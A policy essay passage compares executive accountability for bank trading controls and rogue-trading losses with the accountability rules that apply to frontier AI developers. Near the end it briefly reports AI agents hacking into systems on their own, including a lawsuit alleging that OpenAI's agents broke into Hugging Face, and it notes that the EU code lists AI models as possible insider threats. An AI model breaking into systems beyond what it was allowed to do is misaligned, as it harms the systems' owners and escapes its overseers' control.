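The US relies more on executives' certifications than on documents setting out who is responsible for what. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance director of a listed company to certify its financial reports. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies the same approach to trading controls.

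The rule covers broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers) with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Their automatic controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The firm reviews these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive then certifies that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The firm keeps the certificate in its own records.

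The SEC was mainly worried about computers flooding the market with bad orders, but some of the controls could also catch a rogue trader. A check that counts only orders sent to an exchange would ignore any fictitious trades invented to offset them. But the rule covers securities, so it would have missed most of the trading in the largest frauds. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli built their biggest positions in futures, which a different US agency regulates.

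A chief executive who signs a certificate is responsible for whether it is true on the day they sign it, while a UK senior manager is responsible for what happens in an area of the business for as long as they hold the job. If a chief executive properly certifies the firm's controls in March and a trader finds a way around them in April, the regulator has no case based on the certificate, because it was true when signed. A UK head of markets would still have to notice the trader's odd profits in July and act on them.

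A chief executive who must certify a firm's controls cannot personally test them all, so they typically rely on certificates signed by subordinates. This creates a useful record, but each signature may rest on another that nobody has checked. The US self-regulator FINRA requires a separate annual certificate about a firm's compliance processes, but its rule states that signing it does not by itself make anyone responsible for a line of business.

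Certification does make some failures very easy for a regulator to prove. If the firm never carried out the annual review, the signed certificate is false, and the regulator doesn't need to argue about what a reasonable manager would have done. Certification also sets a deadline for the review, whereas the repair project at Macquarie drifted for two years.

The SEC's first case under the rule shows that a signed certificate can give little protection. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker-dealer Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Earlier that year, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its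 controls complied. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 and counted the defective certificate among the firm's breaches, but announced no penalty against the chief executive.

US regulators can still punish executives without relying on certificates. PA Consulting notes that they can act against almost any employee of a financial firm who breaks the law, engages in unsafe practices or breaches a duty to the firm. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, barred John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. His fine was about seven times the combined total of Jes Staley's two UK fines and Carlos Abarca's one, about £1.8 million. The US regulator did this without a statement of responsibilities, which suggests that the UK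 has imposed few penalties more because of how its regulators use their powers than because they lack them.

### What Australian bankers reported about BEAR

Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023) is the most detailed study of an accountability regime outside the UK. They combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable persons and people who reported to them at 15 Australian organisations. They concluded that BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that those who felt more accountable managed risk more actively and carefully. The executives relied more on slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call "system 2", and less on quick judgement.

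In *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), an earlier summary of the research, bankers described less groupthink in committees, because members knew they would answer as individuals. Senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often, and directors and assurance teams found it easier to work out who was responsible when something went wrong. These changes might have helped at UBS, where a risk committee had dismissed an unexplained discrepancy.

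Before BEAR began, critics predicted that it would frighten executives, make them hard to recruit and discourage them from cooperating across departments. The researchers found little evidence of any of this. The most common complaint was the work of documenting reasonable steps, a problem Andrew Bailey had expected in the UK.

Banks that embraced BEAR improved more than those that did the minimum, and some had not trained executives to delegate well. A money-laundering case at Westpac in late 2019, which led to the departure of its chief executive and chairman, also prompted other banks to review their controls and approve spending that they might previously have refused. Canestrari-Soh warned that this effect could weaken as memories of such scandals faded. As of early 2021, APRA had not taken any enforcement action under the regime.

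The study is good evidence of how executives experienced BEAR, but much weaker evidence of whether it reduced losses. Accountable persons have a reason to tell a researcher that they have become more diligent, because the law requires diligence. They may also believe it and be wrong, as the managers who accepted Kerviel's explanations probably thought they were supervising him. Interviewing subordinates helps, but their knowledge is limited too. The interviews with accountable persons would also have missed people who turned down or left an executive job because of BEAR, which weakens the finding on recruitment.

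BEAR's effects are hard to isolate because a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, was exposing misconduct at Australian banks in 2018 and 2019. The inquiry would have made executives more careful under any law. Surveys in the UK have the same limitation. PA Consulting reports that 94 per cent of the senior managers who answered a PRA survey saw meaningful improvements in behaviour across the industry, while 83 per cent saw them in their own role and among colleagues.

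Internal bank records would provide a better test. BEAR applied to the largest banks a year before the others, so researchers could compare how quickly each group fixed the problems its auditors found between July 2018 and July 2019. If the largest banks sped up first, BEAR would be a plausible cause, though researchers would have to allow for the Royal Commission's extra attention to those banks.

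Macquarie's case is a reason for caution, because BEAR applied to the Australian bank throughout the period when Klein recorded false trades in its Sydney book, yet the bank's project to repair its controls was still delayed. The case shows that a known weakness can go unfixed even when executives are accountable in two countries, though one small fraud at a foreign branch does not refute the interviews.

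### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

Switzerland began considering executive accountability rules after the collapse of Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in March 2023 in a rescue arranged by the government. ABPS (2025), an association of Swiss private banks, observed that apparently nobody had brought a civil or criminal case against any of the bank's former leaders. It thought the law already allowed such cases but was hard to apply, and that this created a feeling of impunity that harmed the whole economy.

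Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, proposed a senior managers regime in April 2024 and published a draft law on 12 August 2026. The draft would make banks with 250 or more employees record who is responsible for which decisions (Swiss Federal Council, *Too-big-to-fail regulations*, 2026). Managers would also sign a declaration of responsibility (Département fédéral des finances, *Liste des mesures proposées dans le cadre de la consultation*). At systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole economy, the most senior and highest-paid managers would have to wait for part of their bonuses and could have to repay them.

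The Federal Council's draft also gives FINMA, the financial regulator, power to fine institutions but not managers. A manager who neglected a trading desk would therefore mainly risk their pay and career, as in Australia. FINMA has argued for stronger powers for several years. It supports the draft and wants Parliament to adopt the measures as a package (FINMA, 2026).

Bankers mostly accept the idea of clear responsibilities but object to the new powers for FINMA. The Swiss Bankers Association points out in *The SBA supports targeted reforms but firmly rejects FINMA as a ‘super-authority’* (2026) that a parliamentary inquiry found FINMA had not made full use of its existing tools during the Credit Suisse crisis. The point is fair, and the UK's experience supports it, but it is an argument for making FINMA use its powers. A regulator that struggles to prove who was in charge also has a good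 reason to want responsibilities written down in advance.

The consultation closed on 19 November 2026. That day, finews.ch's *Bankiervereinigung zerzaust das Reformpaket des Bundesrats* (2026) reported that the association was demanding fundamental changes to the package. According to the law firm CMS's *Switzerland’s too big to fail regulatory package*, the government plans to send a bill to Parliament in 2027, and the rules could not take effect before early 2029, nearly six years after Credit Suisse collapsed.

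## Whether losses from rogue trading fell

No known rogue trader has cost a bank $1 billion since UBS discovered its loss in September 2011. Since then, regulators have rewritten the capital rules, applied detailed guidance on trading controls and begun to hold named executives accountable. It is unclear whether these changes prevented further losses of that size, because such losses were already rare and trading changed after the financial crisis for reasons largely unrelated to rogue traders.

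### The known cases since 1995

| Year found | Firm | Loss | Share of equity | Years hidden | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Barings | $1.5 billion (£927 million) | Over 250% | 2.5 | Basel guidance of 1994 |
| 1995 | Daiwa Bank | $1.1 billion | 14% | 11 | Basel guidance of 1994 |
| 2002 | Allied Irish Banks | $691 million | 15% | 5 | Basel guidance of 1994 and 1998 |
| 2004 | National Australia Bank | $280 million (A$360 million) | 1% | 2 | Basel guidance of 1994 and 1998 |
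| 2008 | Société Générale | $7.2 billion (€4.9 billion) | 16% | 3 | Basel guidance; Basel II just starting |
| 2008 | MF Global, a futures broker | $141 million | 10% | Less than a day | US futures rules |
| 2008 | Caisse d'Epargne | $1.0 billion (€751 million) | 4% | Under 1 | Basel II |
| 2011 | UBS | $2.3 billion | 4% | Nearly 3 | Basel II; European guidance of 2010; UK Approved Persons Regime |
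| 2022 | Macquarie | $58 million | Under 1% | 1.7 | Basel II; SM&CR; Australia's BEAR |

The dollar amounts, equity shares and durations are approximate. The table leaves out JPMorgan Chase's loss of about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012 because the bank had approved the strategy. US prosecutors accused two of its traders of understating the losses, then dropped the charges. If that case is counted as rogue trading, the quiet period starts a year later, after a loss almost as large as Société Générale's.

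Only Barings lost more than its equity. UBS lost more money than Barings, but it was so much larger that the loss took about 4 per cent of its equity. The falling percentages therefore reflect the size of the banks as well as the size of the losses. Later frauds also tended to be shorter, though the decline was uneven. Every bank in the table was operating after the Basel Committee published its advice on separating duties and reconciling records, so this guidance alone was not enough to prevent rogue trading.

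Industrial trading houses offer a rough comparison because the Basel rules do not apply to them. A copper trader at Japan's Sumitomo Corporation hid losses for about ten years, and they had reached $2.6 billion when they came to light in 1996. In 2019 a trader at Mitsubishi Corporation's oil business in Singapore lost about $320 million. If losses shrank at firms that bank regulators do not supervise, something other than bank regulation may be responsible, but two cases are far too few to rely on.

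### Why so few cases cannot show a trend

After Barings, four more banks lost about $1 billion or more: Daiwa, Société Générale, Caisse d'Epargne and UBS. All four losses came to light in the first 16.6 of the nearly 32 years since Barings collapsed. If losses like these struck at random and at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling that early would be

(16.6 ÷ 31.8)⁴ ≈ 7%

Without Caisse d'Epargne, whose loss only just reaches $1 billion, the chance is about 14 per cent. Both figures are weak evidence of a real fall. They also overstate that evidence, because the calculation treats the losses as unrelated, when the falling markets of 2008 contributed to those at both Société Générale and Caisse d'Epargne.

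Société Générale discovered the largest rogue trading loss of all in January 2008. A few weeks earlier, the record had looked almost as good as it does now. No bank had lost $1 billion to a rogue trader for twelve years, and an observer could have credited the Basel guidance of 1994 and 1998, but Jérôme Kerviel was already making unauthorized trades at Société Générale.

The timing of the rules also makes them look more effective than they are. Regulators usually act after an exceptionally bad loss, and an exceptionally bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if the rules don't change. European supervisors wrote their guidance after the record loss of 2008, so almost any later year would have looked like an improvement.

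The table also omits frauds that nobody found. A trader whose unauthorised bets succeed can close the positions, delete the false trades and keep the job. Kerviel was €1.5 billion ahead at the end of 2007, and he might have escaped detection if he had stopped then and found a way to dispose of the profit. Other frauds are still running. Daiwa's lasted eleven years, so a similar one that began in 2016 could still be hidden today.

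Better controls can temporarily increase the number of recorded frauds. A bank that starts catching false trades within a week of booking will record more frauds than one that never catches them, although it loses much less money. To judge the controls, a researcher needs to know the size and duration of each fraud as well as the number of frauds.

### Fraud in the banks' own loss records

Banks' internal records contain thousands of smaller cases. The most detailed public count is in the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), which covers 119 banks in 17 countries. Most of the banks sent data up to the end of 2007 or March 2008. Together, the 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, and the 20 largest losses made up almost 30 per cent of that total.

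The Committee converted each bank's record to a yearly rate and added up the results. For losses of €20,000 or more, the main categories were:

| Type of loss | Number a year | Amount a year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct towards clients and markets | 5,915 | €5,123 million | €0.87 million |
| Processing errors | 9,971 | €2,429 million | €0.24 million |
| Fraud by outsiders | 8,565 | €780 million | €0.09 million |
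| Internal fraud, all business lines | 1,374 | €601 million | €0.44 million |
| Internal fraud in trading and sales | 32 | €146 million | €4.5 million |

Internal fraud accounted for about 6 per cent of the money lost, and misconduct for 52 per cent. Misconduct here covers the fines, settlements and compensation that banks pay for such things as mis-selling. Half of the misconduct losses came from corporate finance, where a few North American banks had paid heavily over accounting frauds at their clients. Even without corporate finance, misconduct cost over four times as much as internal fraud.

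Retail banking had 71 per cent of internal fraud cases, with an average loss of about €200,000. Trading and sales had only 2 per cent of the cases but 24 per cent of the money lost. The 32 trading frauds a year amount to roughly one per bank every four years, so small frauds on trading desks are fairly common, although enormous ones are rare.

These figures cannot include Société Générale's loss. That €4.9 billion, spread over five years of records, would have added €980 million a year, nearly seven times the total for trading fraud at all 119 banks. Internal fraud's share of all losses would have risen from 6 to about 15 per cent. Internal fraud can therefore appear to be a minor or a serious cost, depending on whether the sample includes one very large loss.

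The exercise also cannot show whether fraud was rising or falling. The number of recorded losses rose from 13,691 in 2003 to 36,622 in 2007, but the number of banks reporting any losses more than doubled. The Committee advised caution in comparing these results with those of a similar exercise it had run, which covered only 2001, included 89 banks and used a lower threshold for most of its results.

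More recent figures come from ORX, the banks' data-sharing association. Its member banks lost €13.8 billion to operational failures in 2024, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years, according to *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), which covers 79 banks, puts the total for 2025 at a five-year low.

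We cannot infer much about rogue trading from that fall. ORX attributes the drop in 2024 largely to fewer problems with misconduct and processing, and adds that the way banks report losses may explain part of the decline in numbers. Only its members and buyers of the full report can see the breakdown by business line, so the public totals do not show what happened to fraud on trading desks. Fraud can also rise while total losses fall. In ORX's count of publicly reported losses for the last quarter of 2025, internal fraud was the only type with more cases than in the quarter before, though a single quarter proves little.

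Misconduct is still the largest source of operational losses, averaging 45 per cent of the total at 14 large European banks, according to *At EU banks, bad business practices led op risk losses*. *Operational risk data* reported that Canada's TD Bank topped ORX's table of losses for 2024 after settling a US money-laundering case. Rogue trading would rank well down a list of risks ordered by average cost.

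Federal Reserve staff found that the number of a bank's past losses predicts its future losses better than their size does. A fall in the yearly count of small trading frauds would therefore be better evidence that rogue trading losses had fallen than the absence of another loss as large as Kerviel's, provided that banks had not become worse at detecting small frauds.

### What the UK evaluations measured

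None of the main evaluations of the SM&CR measured losses. They mostly asked people who work under the regime whether it had changed behaviour.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions in 2019 with the law firm Ashurst. It reported "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", according to an article on Mondaq, but found less evidence of the change among other staff. UK Finance's *SMCR* adds that some members thought the regime had created too much complexity and too much attention to recording decisions. The senior managers were judging themselves in a survey run by their own lobby group. Their criticisms are more informative than their praise, because they had less reason to criticise the regime in a report that regulators would read.

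For its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) invited 140 banks and insurers to take part in early 2020, and 120 replied. It also surveyed its own supervisors and interviewed practitioners and advisers. The results were very favourable, with 94 per cent of senior managers seeing better behaviour across the industry, but they came from a narrow group. At each firm, the PRA put one set of questions to the senior manager who oversaw the introduction of the regime and another to the department that ran it. These people knew the regime well, but they were reporting to their regulator on their own project. The PRA acknowledged this difficulty and warned against declaring the "job done".

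Half of the firms thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. This might help prevent rogue trading if managers ask more questions about a profitable desk, but they might equally respond by refusing sensible loans and employing more lawyers.

Some of the PRA's other evidence is harder to dismiss, and it is less flattering:

- Firms reported nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus. The PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had added to these cuts, which its earlier pay rules already required.
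- In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action for conduct breaches by senior managers only 16 times. The PRA called the number of notifications modest.
- In a separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, 66 per cent agreed in 2019 that their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong, up from 58 per cent in 2016.

The employee survey is the best sign that the regime changed something, because subordinates answered the same question about their superiors over time. But the survey had come to cover a wider range of firms, and attitudes might have improved anyway as the financial crisis receded. The small number of disciplinary reports could mean that senior managers behaved well or that firms did not record their managers' breaches. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* says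 banks told the regulator that other firms recorded breaches inconsistently, so under-recording is a real possibility.

Academic lawyers have been more sceptical. In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, Hickman (2022) examined the regime's design and how regulators had applied it. She concluded that it could improve bank culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back. In a later summary, *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) allowed that the shortage of enforcement cases might instead mean that the regime was preventing misconduct. Legal analysis cannot show whether managers feel threatened by a regime that looks weak on paper.

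For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented the regime or worked under it, eight years after it began. They report that firms went into "over-drive" in 2016 and that regulators' attention has since moved elsewhere. The interviewees agreed that documentation and accountability had improved, but they were divided over culture. Low enforcement seemed to matter to them mainly as a signal. Some interviewees in Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* also described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves.

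The interviews fit the view that the regime had its greatest effect when it was new. Like the Australian interviews about BEAR, they do not show whether anyone got better at finding hidden positions.

No published study appears to compare UK banks under the SM&CR with similar banks outside it. The PRA said it could not compare the UK with other countries because so few had several years' experience of such a regime. That would explain why it could not compare regimes, but banks in countries without one could still have served as a control group. HM Treasury (2025) was still asking for quantitative evidence when it consulted on reforming the SM&CR.

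*How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) describes a study of how pay affects banks' risk and value. The study compares UK banks, for which the EU cap on bonuses was removed in October 2023, with EU banks, which kept the cap. The same method is only partly suited to the SM&CR. UK and EU banks were following the same EU capital rules when it began in March 2016, but the UK voted to leave the EU three months later, which affected UK banks in many other ways.

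### Other reasons for fewer large losses

Smaller trading books may explain any fall in rogue trading losses. After 2008 regulators raised capital requirements for market risk, and several large banks cut back their trading. UBS left much of the bond business in 2012. Rogue trades are harder to hide in a smaller operation, and Leeson's huge margin payments would have stood out on a less active desk. If this explanation is right, fraud should have fallen most at the banks that cut trading most, and supervisors could check whether it did.

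The Volcker rule, which US banks had to follow from July 2015, bars them from betting their own money on short-term price movements, though they may still trade for clients and hedge. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli were already forbidden to make the bets that caused their losses, so a second ban would not have deterred them. The rule may help indirectly, because a manager who sees large profits on a desk that is supposed to serve clients has more reason to ask where they came from. It cannot explain much of the record of losses in Europe, where the EU abandoned a similar proposal.

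Changes in clearing and settlement have made invented trades harder to hide. After the financial crisis, governments agreed to push standard derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and keep their own record of every trade. An invented trade has no match in that record. US securities trades also now settle one business day after they are made, down from three before 2017, so a false trade can go unnoticed for less time. Klein got around these controls at Macquarie by giving his trades future clearing dates, but he had much less room to hide them than Kerviel had.

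Better surveillance could explain a fall in losses. Banks bought software to search traders' messages and flag odd trading patterns, particularly after the LIBOR scandal. But alerts help only if someone reads them, and at Macquarie supervisors did not read most of the weekly report that listed Klein's changes. The effect of surveillance is also hard to separate from that of the rules, since banks bought some of the software to satisfy regulators.

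The apparent fall in losses may have been luck. Share prices rose for most of the 2010s, so a trader with a secret bet on rising prices would often have made money and had the chance to get out. This explanation became less convincing in early 2020, when share prices fell by about a third in five weeks. The crash should have exposed large hidden bets on rising prices, just as the falling market of January 2008 exposed Kerviel's, but no comparable case emerged. The crash would not have exposed a trader who had bet on falling prices, but the absence of a case then is better evidence of a real decline than the quiet years before it.

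Clearing and faster settlement seem the most plausible of these explanations, because they apply to banks in many countries and make false trades harder to sustain. Smaller trading books probably also helped. All these changes happened at about the same time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

### What each kind of rule can take credit for

Société Générale and UBS had enough capital to survive losses that would have destroyed Barings several times over. This was mostly general capital. The charge for operational risk contributed very little, and it had barely started in France when Société Générale found its loss. According to UK Finance, UK firms held ten times as much of the highest-quality capital in 2019 as before the crisis reforms, so a loss like UBS's would now threaten a large UK bank even less.

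There is no good evidence that the operational risk charge made fraud rarer. In the 2008 exercise, banks that used or were preparing to use their own models held capital equal to 10.8 per cent of gross income, against 12.8 per cent at other banks. Relative to their size, they also had two to three times as many losses of €1 million or more. The Basel Committee thought the higher frequency was partly because these banks were larger, more complex and better at recording losses, so the comparison does not show that the models did harm, let alone that they did good.

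The same exercise suggests that banks were not allowing for a fraud on this scale. The disaster scenarios they submitted imply that the typical bank expected to lose more than €194 million in a single event only once in a thousand years. Société Générale, a much larger bank than most, had just lost about 25 times that amount.

Guidance on trading controls has a better claim to have reduced losses. It recommended checks, such as compulsory holidays and limits on the face value of trades, that would have exposed Kerviel or Adoboli sooner, and no loss on their scale has occurred since banks had time to act on it. This does not prove that the guidance worked, because the 2010 guidelines applied only in Europe, and banks in the US and Japan have also avoided billion-dollar frauds since then. Those banks may have learned the same lessons from the scandals or from the Basel Committee's broader principles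 of 2011, so the published investigations of Société Générale and UBS might deserve as much credit as the guidelines. Guidance also helps only if banks act on it, and written recommendations did nothing for Macquarie while its repair project was stalled.

The evidence for a reduction in losses is weakest for personal accountability. The quiet period began four and a half years before the SM&CR started, and it extends to countries with no such regime. The regime may have helped to prolong the quiet period in the UK. It has probably made responsibilities clearer and records fuller, since the surveys and interviews agree on those points, though they disagree on others. It is not known whether clearer responsibilities led anyone to find a false trade earlier, and the one substantial UK case since 2016 gives little reason to think they did.

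### A study that could settle the question

Rogue trading losses of $1 billion or more are too rare to show whether a new rule has reduced them. There were five from 1995 to 2011. If the world has 100 large banks and such losses remain as frequent, each bank would suffer one about every 340 years. A researcher would need centuries of data from a single bank to tell whether a rule had halved that rate.

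Small trading frauds are much more useful. At the rate in the 2008 exercise, 40 UK banks would have about 54 trading frauds of €20,000 or more in the five years before the SM&CR, and a matched group of 40 banks elsewhere would have the same number. If the regime halved the UK figure to 27 over the next five years while the other group stayed at 54, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Detecting a reduction of a fifth, to 43, would require more banks, a lower threshold or a longer period.

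The time between the first false trade and its discovery is a better measure than the number of frauds, because a bank with better controls may find more frauds. Supervisors can already calculate it, since the Basel Committee asked banks in its exercise for the dates when each loss occurred and was discovered. If senior manager accountability works, this time should have fallen more at UK banks after March 2016 than at banks elsewhere.

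The comparison would be stronger within a single bank. Many international banks have similar trading desks in London, Frankfurt and New York, which use the same computer systems and answer to the same board. Clearing, surveillance software and market conditions affect all these desks in much the same way, but the SM&CR applies most directly to London. If banks caught false trades sooner only in London, executives' personal responsibility would be a likely reason. The main complication is that a London executive might improve controls in every office, which would hide part of the effect.

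Supervisors could also run an experiment by planting harmless fictitious trades on randomly chosen desks, with the agreement of the bank's board. They would record how long the back office took to question the trades and whether a manager followed up. They could do this before and after a rule change, and compare banks that had adopted the change with banks that had not. They would need safeguards to keep the planted trades from reaching the market, but within months they would learn how well a bank detects false trades, without waiting for a real fraud.

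## Who is personally responsible under current AI rules and proposals

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are not subject to any equivalent of the SM&CR. The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place their duties on the company. A developer can comply with all three without telling a regulator which executive is in charge of safety, and none of the three lets a regulator fine or ban that executive. A voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026 has no legal force. Senior managers in UK finance answer to regulators for AI, but only for how their firms use it.

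| | Does a regulator learn which executive is responsible? | Who can be penalised | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, backed by the AI Act | It receives a description of roles | The company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No | The company | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
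| White House accord | No | Nobody | None |
| UK SM&CR, for AI used in finance | Yes, by name | The firm and the senior manager | Unlimited fine; ban for the manager |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public. The *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. They can choose another, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The code's safety and security chapter includes a commitment to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. It divides the work into four jobs, which closely follow the three lines of defence at a bank:

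| Job | Who should hold it | Equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | Board risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

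A developer that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, though it may propose a different one. The arrangement's most useful rule is that whoever monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. Barings broke the same principle when it let Nick Leeson run both the trading desk and the back office.

The code also requires boards to make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Macquarie's repair project, which drifted for two years with few dedicated staff, shows why that matters. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report them to the authorities.

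The code is much weaker than the SM&CR once something goes wrong. It allows several executives to share ownership of a risk, and regulators do not approve any of them. The safety framework that a developer sends to the European Commission's AI Office must describe how the company allocates responsibility. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation group METR based mainly on the code, includes a section on this. But a company could write "the head of research" in that section, and the AI Office would not necessarily learn who held the post when a dangerous model was released.

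The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). If a head of research ignored a warning, the Commission could fine the company, and the company would decide whether to discipline that person. UBS and Macquarie had the same discretion over their managers.

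One definition in the code goes further than most banking rules by counting senior management among the possible "insider threats" that a developer's security should guard against, along with disgruntled employees and the AI models themselves. The code therefore relies on executives to manage a risk that one of them could cause.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those are. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and for a developer at the revenue threshold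 these are at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue per violation. The EU's maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

SB 53 focuses more on protecting individual employees than on imposing duties on individual executives. It protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Directors and officers receive quarterly updates on these reports, but the company must exclude anyone whom the report accuses. That exception addresses the problem at Barclays, where Jes Staley tried to find out who wrote a letter criticising him.

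Earlier bills in California and New York came closer to identifying a responsible person. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and to send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the most expensive models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior staff. The final version, amended in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law and requires governance practices instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an AI office within the state's financial regulator.

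Designating someone would have been a modest step, since neither bill set a personal penalty for poor supervision, but it would have given investigators a person to start with. Hong Kong's Manager-in-Charge rules offer a similar benefit.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai), xAI (Elon Musk), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The two-page text commits each company to four layers of checks:

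1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

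The first layer resembles the first line of defence, except that it describes controls without specifying which manager owns the risk. The second is harder to place because the internal team's job is closer to that of a bank's internal auditors than its risk function. None of the four layers clearly assigns anyone to argue that a model is too dangerous to release. The EU code comes closer to doing so with its separate risk executive.

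The third layer goes beyond the three lines of defence by adding an outside auditor. Its value depends on what the auditor may examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes risks in the models (such as dangerous abilities), in the surrounding systems (such as weak access controls), and in governance (such as how the company approves a release and who can override a safeguard). Under the accord, auditors are to assess "controls, monitoring, and detection". A company could read that as covering only the first two kinds of risk and leaving out its chief executive's decisions.

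The executives signed the accord in person, but on behalf of their companies. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes a passage stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". No layer has a named person in charge, and a company does not have to tell the government whom it has chosen. A signature on the accord carries less weight than the yearly certificate a US brokerage chief signs about trading controls, because the accord only promises future conduct and so cannot be false when signed.

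Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the only individual Trump offered to name was someone outside the companies who would oversee the accord. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

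That summary is fair, though the accord may still prove useful. It says lawmakers might eventually turn the four steps into law. A legislature that did so could add one sentence requiring each company to put a named executive in charge of the first two layers.

### Two bills in Congress

Two days after the signing, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy. The bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

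The bill responds to a gap in existing law. The main US computer crime statute generally requires intentional access to a system, and an engineer whose AI agent breaks into a company's systems by itself may not have intended it to. Liability for "developers" would help close that gap, but a developer is normally a company, and courts can convict and fine a company without convicting anyone who runs it. Unless the law also makes officers liable for failing to prevent an offence, prosecutors usually have to show that an executive took part in the offence or helped cause it.

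The other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Executives can be easier to hold liable under a criminal ban than under a duty to supervise, because a chief executive who knowingly orders a forbidden project takes part in the offence. But a ban does not specify who must supervise the models a company may still build. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

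People harmed by an AI agent can also sue under existing law. Duball describes a class action in which the defendant is again the company. The plaintiffs are suing OpenAI because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying that the agents acted on their own.

### Should executives be personally liable?

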